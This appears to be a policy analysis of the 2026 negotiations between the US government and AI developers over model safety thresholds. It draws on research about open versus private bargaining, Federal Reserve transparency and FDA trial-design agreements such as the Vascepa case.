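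OpenAI launched a preview on June 26 for about 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company was acting at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, a milder description than Axios' report that officials had approved the partners. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

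OpenAI's published threshold did not require this treatment for GPT-5.6. The strongest version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged that it fell short of Critical. The government's classified threshold was not due for another five weeks. Until then, officials were informally judging models by whether they resembled one of Anthropic's, and developers could not know in advance how similar a model had to be to count.

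CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the company had a green light for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI had also told reporters that it had received a green light from government leaders.

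Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. Altman approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go more smoothly. Without details of the changes, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found real weaknesses in GPT-5.6 or whether OpenAI offered enough small changes to satisfy them.

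### The August framework

The administration finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and arranged to brief companies on August 4. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. Although the framework is unclassified, the White House declined to publish it or say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

Reports disagree about how much developers helped write the framework. Constantin reported on August 3 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On the day of the briefing, Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen its details. Both reports could be true if the companies had read an earlier draft and were waiting for the final text, or if different employees had spoken to each outlet, but neither report confirms either explanation.

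Whether the companies saw a draft matters because the order told officials to design the framework together with developers. If they did see one, they could have objected to particular terms. If not, their influence came from the June disputes and from general discussions, such as Anthropic's talks with officials that month on a formal policy. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. In that case the companies would have recognised most of it, but a developer without an invitation would have had to decide whether to join a scheme it couldn't read.

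In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) confirms that it was still unpublished on October 13.

### Consent under the threat of export controls

In mid-July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. One asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that Commerce had sent the Anthropic letter without review by other departments, which he said such letters did not require.

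Kessler's answer undermines the White House's description of the system as purely voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the system voluntary "in name only". The left-leaning think tank argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the order, the export controls, the restricted launch and the secret framework let the president decide who gets a powerful model and when. It fears that officials could use this power to favour a friendly company or political party. Conner wrote both this critique and the October article. Sacks, from the opposite side of politics, had warned of much the same outcome in May.

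The administration can reasonably reply that governments often keep emergency powers alongside voluntary schemes, and that a model that helps people break into computer systems may justify using them. Kessler insisted that officials had assessed the risk for themselves and had not acted on a phone call. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

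The critics' description fits the two flagship models well, since Anthropic restored Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone only after officials were satisfied. It fits OpenAI's cybersecurity model less well, because the June 22 update to that model met little resistance even though Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Releases since August are hard to judge because the framework is unpublished. In one respect developers were worse off than under an ordinary licensing law, which would normally state what an applicant has to prove and allow an appeal.

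Whether the companies agreed to anything depends partly on what would have happened if they had refused. Contract law, as a rough guide, generally doesn't hold people to a promise they made because an improper threat left them no reasonable alternative. A company that settles to avoid a lawsuit a regulator is entitled to bring is still bound. Export experts doubted that Commerce was entitled to use its power in this way, and the controls ended without a court ruling on the question. Anthropic could have sued, but its best models might have stayed offline for months while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of around $965 billion. Its position in June was much closer to that of someone under an improper threat than to that of a company settling a legitimate lawsuit.

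Anthropic probably did not mind some of its concessions. It had supported voluntary testing before the controls existed, was already working with CAISI and had long asked for common rules. Its commitments on early access and joint research extended those policies. But it is hard to imagine the company changing the classifier so quickly without the threat, because it regarded the bypass as trivial and knew that the fix would annoy customers.

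OpenAI's motives are less clear. It had backed the order in May and begun consulting officials before Lutnick acted against Anthropic. But two weeks after watching a rival lose its models overnight, it accepted a launch plan it openly disliked. It may have complied out of fear, or because it wanted a good relationship with the officials who would review its later models.

The two sides settled without agreeing on the facts. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic still maintained that the bypass had exposed no dangerous capability beyond that of ordinary models. Lutnick wrote in his letters that the company had taken adequate steps, but did not concede that the original concern was mistaken. They had agreed on a remedy for one model, but had no shared safety threshold to determine what to do about the next one.

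### The September accord and the December deadlines

The administration's next agreement required much less. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

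Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would check it independently, and a committee of independent directors would oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

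Trump described the accord as morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. It sets no safety threshold, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company intended to tolerate a great deal of risk.

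All six companies could easily sign the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI already used outside testers, and the Illinois law adopted in July required audits anyway. Meta's signature is more informative because the company had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and, by several accounts, had opposed the May order. Zuckerberg praised the accord as a significant step. Meta most likely signed because the accord required less of it than the Code did, though after June it may also have been unwise to turn down a White House invitation.

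Officials met the companies again on December 3, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and announced deadlines. By December 31, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then. A government task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

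## Whether private talks make agreement more likely

Most of the American talks in 2026 took place in private, but Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended their dispute without agreeing on the facts. One case cannot show whether they would have done better or worse in public. Researchers have compared open and closed talks in laboratories, legislatures, trade disputes and a central bank, but not in negotiations over AI.

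The case for privacy is that negotiators are more likely to reach a deal when nobody is watching, and that they argue better, for instance by admitting doubts or changing their minds. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. A committee can agree quickly because its members keep their doubts to themselves, and two sides can discuss a problem candidly and still refuse to settle.

### Why an audience can prevent a deal

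The political scientist David Stasavage modeled the problem formally in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). In his model, a representative bargains with another party on behalf of constituents. A company's negotiator might represent investors and staff, while an official might represent voters or the president. The representative knows more than the constituents about what the other side will accept, and the constituents can't be sure that the representative shares their goals.

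Suppose the representative learns that the other side will accept only a moderate offer. If the talks are open, the constituents see the representative make that offer but can't tell whether it was the best available or whether the representative secretly favours the other side. Loyal and disloyal representatives therefore both have an incentive to demand more than the other side is likely to accept, to avoid looking disloyal. The constituents then learn little from a tough demand, and the talks are more likely to break down.

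An honest concession can make a loyal representative look disloyal. In a hypothetical example, constituents think 30 out of 100 representatives are disloyal. Disloyal representatives always make a moderate offer, while loyal ones make it only when the other side will accept nothing tougher, which is half the time. So 30 disloyal and 35 loyal representatives make the same offer. Constituents who see the offer should therefore raise their estimate of disloyalty from 30% to 46% (30 ÷ 65), even though most of the representatives making it are loyal.

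When talks are private, constituents see only the result, so a representative gets no credit for a tough demand that fails and has less reason to make one. But privacy also protects a disloyal representative. In Stasavage's model, constituents may prefer open talks, despite the higher risk of failure, if they seriously doubt whose interests their representative serves. People who suspect that officials are too close to the AI industry have this doubt.

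Fingleton and Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, but in their model the constituents are unsure how skilled the negotiator is at judging what the other side wants. When talks are public, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, because they want to look skilled.

In both models, "closed" means that outsiders see the final deal but not the offers. Neither model covers a threshold that stays classified, which would leave constituents with almost nothing to judge. The models show how an audience could cause hardening, in which parties end up less willing to concede than when they began, but not how often this happens.

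### A worked example

In an invented example, a government and a developer negotiate how many days of early access the government will get before a model's release. The government opens at 90 days but would accept as few as 40, while the developer opens at 14 and would accept as many as 40. The opening figures match those in the real dispute of May 2026.

In private, a government that starts at 90 days and a developer that starts at 14 can settle at 40. The government gives up 50 days and the developer gives up 26.

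Now suppose the talks are public, and the government's supporters see every day it gives up as a sign of weakness. A negotiator's concession cost is the standing it loses with its own side by giving ground. If this cost becomes too high once the government has come down from 90 days to 50, the government has to stop there. The developer won't go above 40, so no deal is possible, even though both sides would otherwise have accepted 40 days.

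More generally, let *c* be the most days the government can give up in public. The lowest figure it can accept is then 40 or 90 − *c*, whichever is higher. The developer's limit is 40, so a deal requires *c* to be at least 50.

The result depends heavily on the opening demand. If the government had opened at 80 days, it could have given up 40 and still reached a deal. An audience therefore reduces the chance of agreement most when it also encourages the negotiator to start too high, as Stasavage's model predicts.

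The outcome also depends on how much the two sides' limits overlap. If the developer would have accepted up to 55 days, the two sides could still have settled in public, somewhere between 50 and 55. The government would have done better than its private minimum of 40 because backing down in public would have been too damaging. Some negotiators seek an audience for this reason. If the developer would have accepted only 30 days, privacy alone could not have produced a deal, because the government would have refused anything below 40.

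In the real dispute, after reporters had published the 90-day figure, the White House still came down by 60 days. Conceding evidently did it less harm than this example assumes.

### Negotiators under observation

Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on how an audience affects bargaining. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a briefing, prepare, and bargain over a simplified problem, usually within two hours. Some bargain while teammates or strangers watch, and others in private. The researchers record how far each side moves from its opening position, so the results are evidence about whether people reach a deal, not how well they argue.

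Druckman (1994), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, combined the results of 25 years of such experiments. He converted each result into a correlation, where 0 means a condition made no difference and 1 means it completely determined whether people yielded. His 1993 working paper of the same title gives figures for individual studies.

The psychologists Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and their colleagues ran two of the experiments. Druckman classifies the first, from 1981, as a comparison of talks that teammates could and could not see. In the second, from 1986, constituents watched some of the negotiators. In both, negotiators yielded less when they were observed, with correlations close to 0.3. Judging from the statistics, each experiment had only about 60 to 80 negotiators or pairs.

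The average correlation for visibility was 0.28. If half of all negotiators yield overall, this corresponds roughly to 64% yielding in private and 36% in front of an audience. That would be a large difference in a real negotiation, though the experiments measured how much people yielded rather than sorting them into those who yielded and those who didn't.

The effect was larger when people had more to lose. The correlation was 0.39 in a 1970 experiment by Brown, where participants had to describe embarrassing feelings in front of an audience and lost something if they departed from their instructions. It was 0.18 in an experiment by Druckman and Rozelle, where participants defended opinions they didn't hold and had nothing material at stake.

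Representing other people also made negotiators less willing to yield, but the average correlation was just 0.24. It was higher in experiments where teammates were present or where the negotiator answered to a superior. In one of these experiments, delegates yielded less than leaders. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the 2026 talks themselves. This may have made concessions easier than sending delegates would have, although they still had investors and staff to satisfy.

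One experiment, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984), found instead that representatives yielded more than people negotiating for themselves, with a correlation of 0.46. Druckman attributes this to the representatives' cooperative approach, which led them to make concessions to get a settlement. An audience that wants a deal can therefore push negotiators towards one. A developer's investors may want a quick launch more than a tough negotiator. Its safety staff may want the company to hold out for stricter terms, or for looser ones if they think officials have misunderstood the risk.

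Laboratory experiments may understate the effect of an audience, since a student has little to lose by looking weak in front of classmates. Druckman also ran a simulation in which scientists and diplomats played delegates at a conference on industrial emissions. They judged the amount of media coverage particularly important to their decisions in the later stages. This is suggestive, but it relies on the participants' own view of what influenced them, and the simulation changed several other conditions at the same time.

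### Studying the issues before taking a position

In these experiments, how people prepared for the talks mattered more than whether anyone watched. The psychologist Bernard Bass (1966) and Druckman (1967 and 1968) had some participants plan a strategy, usually with their own side. Others studied the issues without fixing a position, either with their own side or with people from the other side.

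The average correlation between studying the issues and yielding was 0.39. On the same rough scale as before, about 70% of those who studied would yield, compared with 30% of those who planned a strategy. In the working paper, Druckman had too few experiments of each kind to test reliably whether preparation had a larger effect than visibility. In the published article, which covers nine conditions instead of eight, the effect of preparation is still among the strongest and that of visibility among the weakest.

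Individual results varied more than the average suggests. In Druckman's 1968 experiment, strategy groups received precise instructions for drawing up formal positions, and two comparisons each gave a correlation of 0.48. In his 1967 experiment, the method of preparation was left vague and there was almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.03. Drawing up a formal position may therefore do more harm than thinking about tactics.

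In Bass's experiment, people who planned strategies took much longer to settle (a correlation of 0.67) but yielded only slightly less (0.17). His participants had nine issues to resolve and no deadline, whereas Druckman's in 1968 had four issues and a deadline. Bass suspected that some of the groups he had told to study the issues were secretly planning strategies, which would have made the difference in yielding look smaller.

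Another experiment, by Klimoski (1972), found almost no difference in how long study groups and strategy groups took. Druckman attributes this to Klimoski's study groups having become as close-knit as his strategy groups. Teams may hold out because their members feel loyal to one another, whatever they did beforehand. If so, having officials and developers study a problem together should work better than having each side study it alone.

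Joint preparation of this kind seems to be the most practical lesson of these experiments for AI, and the joint testing that CAISI and UK AISI do with developers resembles it. A government and a developer could examine a model together before either names a threshold. Even if that study had to be confidential, they could negotiate in public afterwards and still benefit from having prepared together. With the 90-day window, officials did the opposite and settled on a figure in a draft order before they resolved the companies' objections.

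These experiments are a limited guide to threshold talks because their participants mostly had information of roughly equal quality, while a developer knows far more about its model than officials do. Studying the model together could make officials more accommodating, either because they have learned something true or because they have come to rely on the developer's account.

### Open meetings in American state legislatures

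The best evidence against the case for privacy comes from real legislatures. Many American states have "sunshine laws" that require public bodies to meet in the open, but many state legislatures have become exempt in recent decades. Legislators defend the exemptions by saying that openness prevents deals and causes gridlock.

Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, tested this claim. Because states adopted their laws and exemptions at different times, they could compare legislatures whose rules had changed with legislatures whose rules stayed the same over the same period. This kept them from attributing to open meetings any rise in gridlock that was happening everywhere, for instance because the parties were moving apart.

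Harden and Kirkland measured how much legislation passed, how polarised and partisan legislators were, how much policy changed, and how late the budget was. Openness had negligible effects, and these were in contradictory directions. The estimates were also precise, which matters because an imprecise estimate near zero would not rule out a large effect. They concluded that transparency does not inhibit political compromise. In their supporting information, they also check whether the states had followed similar trends before their rules changed, and repeat the analysis with other statistical methods.

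Several of these outcomes directly measure whether legislators reached a deal. Budget delay is the most useful here, because legislators must agree on a budget by a deadline, and people notice when they miss it. The study also covers real politicians with careers at stake over many years, which no laboratory experiment can do. It gives reason to doubt officials and developers who say they could not compromise in public, since state legislators said the same about their own work and turned out to be wrong.

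An audience could still matter more in AI talks. Open-meeting laws apply to official meetings, but politicians can talk elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which examines talks between national governments in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that as formal meetings become more open, negotiators have an incentive to move sensitive discussions to informal settings, including breaks. If state legislators did the same, Harden and Kirkland measured the effect of opening official meetings while private talks continued. Their result would then show that governments can safely open formal proceedings, but not that negotiators can manage without any privacy.

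Legislators may also have had little reason to perform in open meetings because voters weren't watching. In their later book, *The Illusion of Accountability*, Kirkland and Harden again found that open meetings did not change how legislators behaved. The University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry* reports that some respondents in states with open-meeting laws were less likely to know which party controlled their lower chamber. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have investors, rivals and journalists who follow their disagreements with Washington.

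The book does link open legislatures to a larger number of organised interest groups. In debates over AI thresholds, these groups would include industry lobbies and safety campaigners, so opening the talks might change who applies pressure without making agreement less likely.

The type of audience may matter too. *It's Transparent*, Weeks's master's thesis on state legislators from 2010 to 2016, found that primary elections might promote or discourage cooperation between the parties, depending on how open committee meetings were. General elections made no difference. Committed party members vote in primaries, so this fits the idea that a politician's own side matters more than the general public. The evidence is modest, though, and legislators can sponsor a bill together without having bargained over it.

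Evidence from trade disputes, by contrast, suggests that private talks make agreement more likely. Before a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) goes to a panel, the governments involved must try to settle it in private consultations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* notes evidence that governments are more likely to settle behind closed doors. Trade disputes resemble AI talks more closely than state budgets do, because a few well-informed parties bargain over a technical question and each has a strong interest group at home. But governments may choose privacy for the disputes they already expect to settle, which would make closed talks look more effective than they are.

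### What publicity did to debate at the Federal Reserve

The best-known evidence on the effects of publicity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of the old meetings still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and members quickly came to expect the same for future meetings.

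Researchers could compare what the same people said before and after they knew outsiders would read it. The Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan. They studied what members said because formal votes concealed most dissent. Members voted against the decision only about 7.5% of the time but disagreed aloud about short-term interest rates roughly 30% of the time. They found that publication made members more reluctant to voice dissent, and their 2004 working paper reports this for opinions on both current interest rates and the direction of future policy.

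In Stasavage's two studies, an audience makes people more stubborn in a bargaining model and more agreeable at the Federal Reserve, because the two audiences reward different things. Constituents reward a bargaining representative for loyalty, which the representative can show by making demands. Outsiders judge a committee member on expertise, and a member unsure of their own judgement risks less by agreeing with the chairman than by being wrong alone.

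Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as costs. They used software to measure what members talked about from 1989 to 1997, and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented prepared views on the economy. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

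The policy discussion became more scripted after 1993. Members spoke about 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. These averages are only suggestive, because the economy was also changing and staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions.

A comparison between newer and more experienced members avoids much of this difficulty. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy or in editing should affect everyone. Hansen and colleagues estimated how much more a new member changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve:

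| Part of the meeting | What the researchers measured | Extra change among newer members |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | Numbers used | +48% |
| The economy | Time spent on data | +24% |
| The policy decision | Separate statements | −34% |
| The policy decision | Questions asked | −52% |
| The policy decision | Predicted chance of not dissenting | +3.5% |

In the discussion of the economy, the range of topics newer members raised also widened relative to that of their experienced colleagues. Newer members seem to have prepared more but challenged the chairman less. Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison as if the rule had changed in 1990 and found no similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the differences were already developing.

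The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on preparation. Hansen and colleagues did not find a general fall in disagreement, since the predicted chance that a member would not dissent barely changed across all members. When they compared newer and older members using Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, newer members again appeared to dissent less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

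The researchers then asked whether newer members had become more or less useful to the committee. They measured a member's influence by whether others later took up the topics that member had raised. Newer members gained influence after 1993, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. Their influence over him rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the method. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. Their measure assumes that members take up a topic because it is informative, but they might do so for other reasons.

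The Federal Reserve studies all concern the quality of argument, and they provide almost no evidence on whether privacy helps two independent parties reach a deal. The committee had to set an interest rate at the end of each meeting, and University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes the chair's role in its decisions as uniquely powerful. No member could prevent a decision by walking out, as a developer or government can in talks over safety thresholds.

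Unanimous votes are also a poor guide to what committee members think. EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026) argues that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee sometimes disagreed more during a run of unanimous votes between 2022 and 2024 than at Jerome Powell's last meeting as chair in 2026, when four of them voted against the decision. A joint announcement by a government and a developer might similarly hide serious disagreement over what a threshold means.

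The Federal Reserve is a better model for the expert groups that advise on AI thresholds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, advises the company's leadership much as Greenspan's colleagues advised him. If such a group expected outsiders to read its discussions in five years, its junior members might examine the test results more carefully but hesitate to say that the leadership was wrong. At the Federal Reserve, members conformed in the part of the meeting that Greenspan opened, so a company could reduce this hesitation by collecting written opinions before the leadership states its view.

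The five-year delay also limits the comparison. Members worried about their long-term reputations rather than the next morning's market reaction. Negotiators whose offers appeared in the press within hours would face different and probably stronger pressure.

### Public and closed debates in parliaments

Parliaments are a more political comparison, because members belong to rival parties and answer to voters. In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and colleagues used an index of how well people argue to score speeches from debates in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The index covers, among other things, whether speakers give reasons for their demands, appeal to the common good, and respect opponents and their arguments.

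Politicians showed more respect for one another in closed committees, but in public debates they justified their demands more fully and appealed more often to the common good. This partly matches the Federal Reserve results, in which publicity led people to prepare their arguments more thoroughly and made the discussion less of a conversation.

The two settings differed in more than secrecy. A committee is smaller than a full chamber, its members often know the subject better, and it usually meets before the parties have committed to a final position. Any of these differences could make people more respectful. A small technical meeting between a developer and CAISI would keep most of these advantages even if the two published a record afterwards.

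The comparison also measured how politicians argued, not whether they then agreed. Respect probably makes a deal easier, but people can be courteous while refusing to compromise. The finding that people explain themselves better in public may be more useful for AI thresholds. A developer that has to justify a threshold to outsiders must say why it chose that level, whereas in a private meeting with officials it may only need to say what it will accept.

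### Several companies facing one government

Most of these models and experiments involve two sides, but threshold talks may involve one government and several competing developers. In such talks, privacy can affect who gets the better terms as well as whether the parties reach a deal.

*Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports an experiment in which participants could communicate publicly or privately. When they had to compete, they used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power, and made back-room deals. When they didn't have to compete, they chose to communicate publicly, and the outcomes were more equal. Requiring all communication to be public in the competitive setting reduced competition and also made the outcomes more equal.

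An American official who can delay one company's model and approve another's holds similar power. If each developer negotiates separately, it can't tell what its rivals have offered. It may concede more than it needs to, or obtain a lenient threshold that the others would have objected to. Anthropic and OpenAI settled with the government separately in the summer of 2026, and neither could see all the other's terms. Separate talks might have made each deal quicker, but they did not produce a common standard.

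One remedy would be to let all the developers see every proposal while keeping the press out. Developers would be less able to make side deals with officials, and no company would have to concede in front of its investors. Competition law and trade secrets would make this hard to arrange. The experiment is only a partial guide, since its participants were competing for favours, whereas developers and governments share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

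*Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private WTO consultations allow governments to strike deals that disadvantage other countries, and tests the idea against records of trade in the disputed products. Those countries can at least look for the damage in their export figures. But someone exposed to a cyberattack because a government and a developer agreed on too high an AI safety threshold might never learn that a private deal had anything to do with it.

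## Whether privately agreed standards last

A private agreement on a threshold is easy to keep while no model is near it. It becomes harder to keep when a model produces results that one side dislikes or when outsiders read the terms. Almost no AI thresholds have been tested this way, but drug regulators have decades of experience with similar agreements. They tell companies in confidence what evidence they would accept, then have to judge the results years later, partly in public.

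### How a Special Protocol Assessment works

A large drug trial can take years, so a company wants to know before starting one that the regulator will accept the design. In the United States, it can ask the FDA for a written agreement called a Special Protocol Assessment. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), describes the steps.

The company normally meets officials first. It then submits the complete plan for one trial that hasn't yet begun, including the statistical analysis, with specific questions. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days, or later if it consults outside experts. The company can correct simple flaws during that time, but substantial new material restarts the review period. If the FDA doesn't agree to the plan, the company can revise it, ask for a meeting, or run the trial anyway and hope the results persuade reviewers.

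An agreement covers the features that determine whether a trial can support approval, such as which patients may enter, the dose, the result to be measured and the method of analysis. The two sides therefore settle the measure and the standard of proof in private. The agreement does not guarantee approval, because the FDA still judges the whole application, including any safety problems.

Once the trial starts, the law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company can consent in writing, or the head of the FDA division reviewing the drug can find that a serious scientific problem has emerged since testing began, one that the FDA has to resolve to judge whether the drug is safe and works. The FDA's examples include new data that cast doubt on whether the agreed result matters to patients, a safety problem in similar drugs, a change in how doctors diagnose the disease, and the discovery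 that the company left out relevant facts. The FDA is also no longer bound if the company departs from the agreed plan in an important way.

Before withdrawing, the division must explain its reasons in writing and offer a meeting. The company can meet officials again after the decision and then appeal to more senior ones.

The FDA rarely withdraws these agreements. It says its main drug centre made more than 1,000 of them from the 1997 law through 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1%. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (Rosebraugh, 2015), an FDA official's statement to a court, gives slightly different figures of ten withdrawals in about 1,000 agreements over seven years. These figures don't show how often agreements survive a serious challenge, because in most cases there was probably no new evidence that would have given the FDA a reason to withdraw.

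### The ANCHOR trial

The best-known withdrawal concerned Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug made by Amarin that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2012, the FDA approved Vascepa for people with very high triglyceride levels, above 500 milligrams per decilitre. Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group of people who were already taking statins for cholesterol but still had triglyceride levels between 200 and 499.

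Amarin and the FDA signed an agreement for this second use in July 2009. The trial, ANCHOR, would test whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides over 12 weeks. Doctors treat these patients mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes, and triglycerides were a surrogate, a quick measurement that stands in for those outcomes. To check the outcomes themselves, the FDA required Amarin to set up a much longer trial, REDUCE-IT, and to enrol at least half its patients before applying for approval based on ANCHOR. Amarin said that meeting this condition took more than $100 million and over 16 months.

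ANCHOR met every numerical goal in the agreement. Triglycerides fell by 21.5% relative to placebo, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013.

By then, evidence had cast doubt on the surrogate. Rosebraugh describes three large trials of other drugs that lowered triglycerides in people taking statins. ACCORD-Lipid, published in March 2010, tested fenofibrate. AIM-HIGH, published in December 2011, tested niacin in 3,414 people and stopped early because the drug wasn't helping. HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin again in 25,673 people, with results reported in March 2013, a few weeks after Amarin applied. None showed that adding the second drug prevented heart attacks or other cardiovascular events.

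On October 16, 2013, the FDA put the question to a committee of outside experts at a public meeting. The committee voted 9 to 2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT had finished. NEJM (2013) reports that members also worried about ANCHOR's mineral oil placebo. "Bad" cholesterol had risen by 9% in the placebo group, so the oil might not have been inert. The members decided that Vascepa did lower triglycerides, though it was hard to measure exactly how much. They were not convinced that patients would benefit.

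The FDA withdrew the agreement 13 days later. Amarin appealed, arguing that the committee would have favoured approval if the FDA had asked it to vote on the use the agreement supported. In December, the agency told Amarin that the appeal and the drug application were now separate decisions, according to a company filing (Amarin, 2013). The next month, the FDA refused to reinstate the agreement. BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA* reports that the reviewing division told the company that its evidence supported testing whether Vascepa prevents cardiovascular events, which was the purpose of REDUCE-IT. More senior officials rejected two further appeals in 2014, and the FDA turned down the application in April 2015.

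Amarin then sued, but did not ask the court to restore the agreement. The company argued that the First Amendment allowed it to tell doctors truthfully about ANCHOR's results, and a federal judge granted it preliminary protection that August. No court decided whether the FDA had been entitled to withdraw from the agreement.

In the REDUCE-IT trial, whose results came out in 2018, 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event over about five years, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo. In December 2019, six years after withdrawing the ANCHOR agreement, the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk.

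### What Amarin and the FDA could each claim

Amarin had done everything it promised. It could also point out that the FDA had known about the first failed trial, ACCORD-Lipid, for years. The two sides amended the ANCHOR agreement in May 2010, two months after that trial's results appeared, and signed another agreement for REDUCE-IT in August 2011. The failed trials tested different kinds of drug from Amarin's. Until April 2015, the FDA let the makers of two of those drugs, Trilipix and Niaspan, keep their approvals for use alongside statins, while it refused Amarin a similar one.

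The FDA could answer that one disappointing trial hadn't settled the matter. When it asked another committee about Trilipix in May 2011, nine of the 13 members wanted to keep the approval, six of them with a changed label, and four wanted to withdraw it. HPS2-THRIVE was far larger than AIM-HIGH and much more likely to detect any benefit. After HPS2-THRIVE also failed, the agency removed the statin-related approvals from both rival drugs, so it eventually held everyone to the same standard.

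REDUCE-IT didn't prove the FDA wrong about the surrogate. Patients on Vascepa benefited to a similar extent whether or not their triglycerides fell to a normal level, which suggests the drug works largely in some other way. A 2020 trial found that another omega-3 drug lowered triglycerides but didn't prevent cardiovascular events. Some cardiologists also think the mineral oil, which REDUCE-IT used again, made Vascepa look better than it was, though FDA reviewers judged the effect too small to explain the result.

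Given the evidence available in 2013, the FDA was right to withdraw from the agreement. By approving the new use, it would have told doctors that lowering triglycerides was worthwhile in these patients when three trials suggested otherwise. Amarin could fairly complain that it alone bore the loss from a scientific mistake both sides had made.

Confidentiality doesn't seem to have caused that mistake. According to Rosebraugh, the evidence available at the time suggested that these changes in blood fats would lower cardiovascular risk. A public committee in 2009 might well have chosen the same surrogate. The open meeting in 2013 mattered more because the FDA's experts had to answer whether ANCHOR's result benefited patients, not only whether Amarin had met its targets.

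FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*, by contrast, argues that each time the FDA withdraws from a special protocol assessment agreement, it makes such agreements less valuable, particularly when the trial is complete or nearly so. The biotechnology trade group BIO warned that the grounds for withdrawal were open to interpretation, which might deter companies from seeking agreements. But a regulator that never withdrew would have to approve drugs on standards it no longer believed in.

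### Europe's confidential scientific advice

The FDA's figures show how often it withdrew from agreements, but not whether companies with agreements won approval more often than those without. European researchers have made a similar comparison for the confidential "scientific advice" that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives companies on how to design their trials. Unlike an American agreement, this advice binds neither side. *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* explains that the advice concerns plans rather than results, so the agency doesn't judge a drug's data until the company applies for approval.

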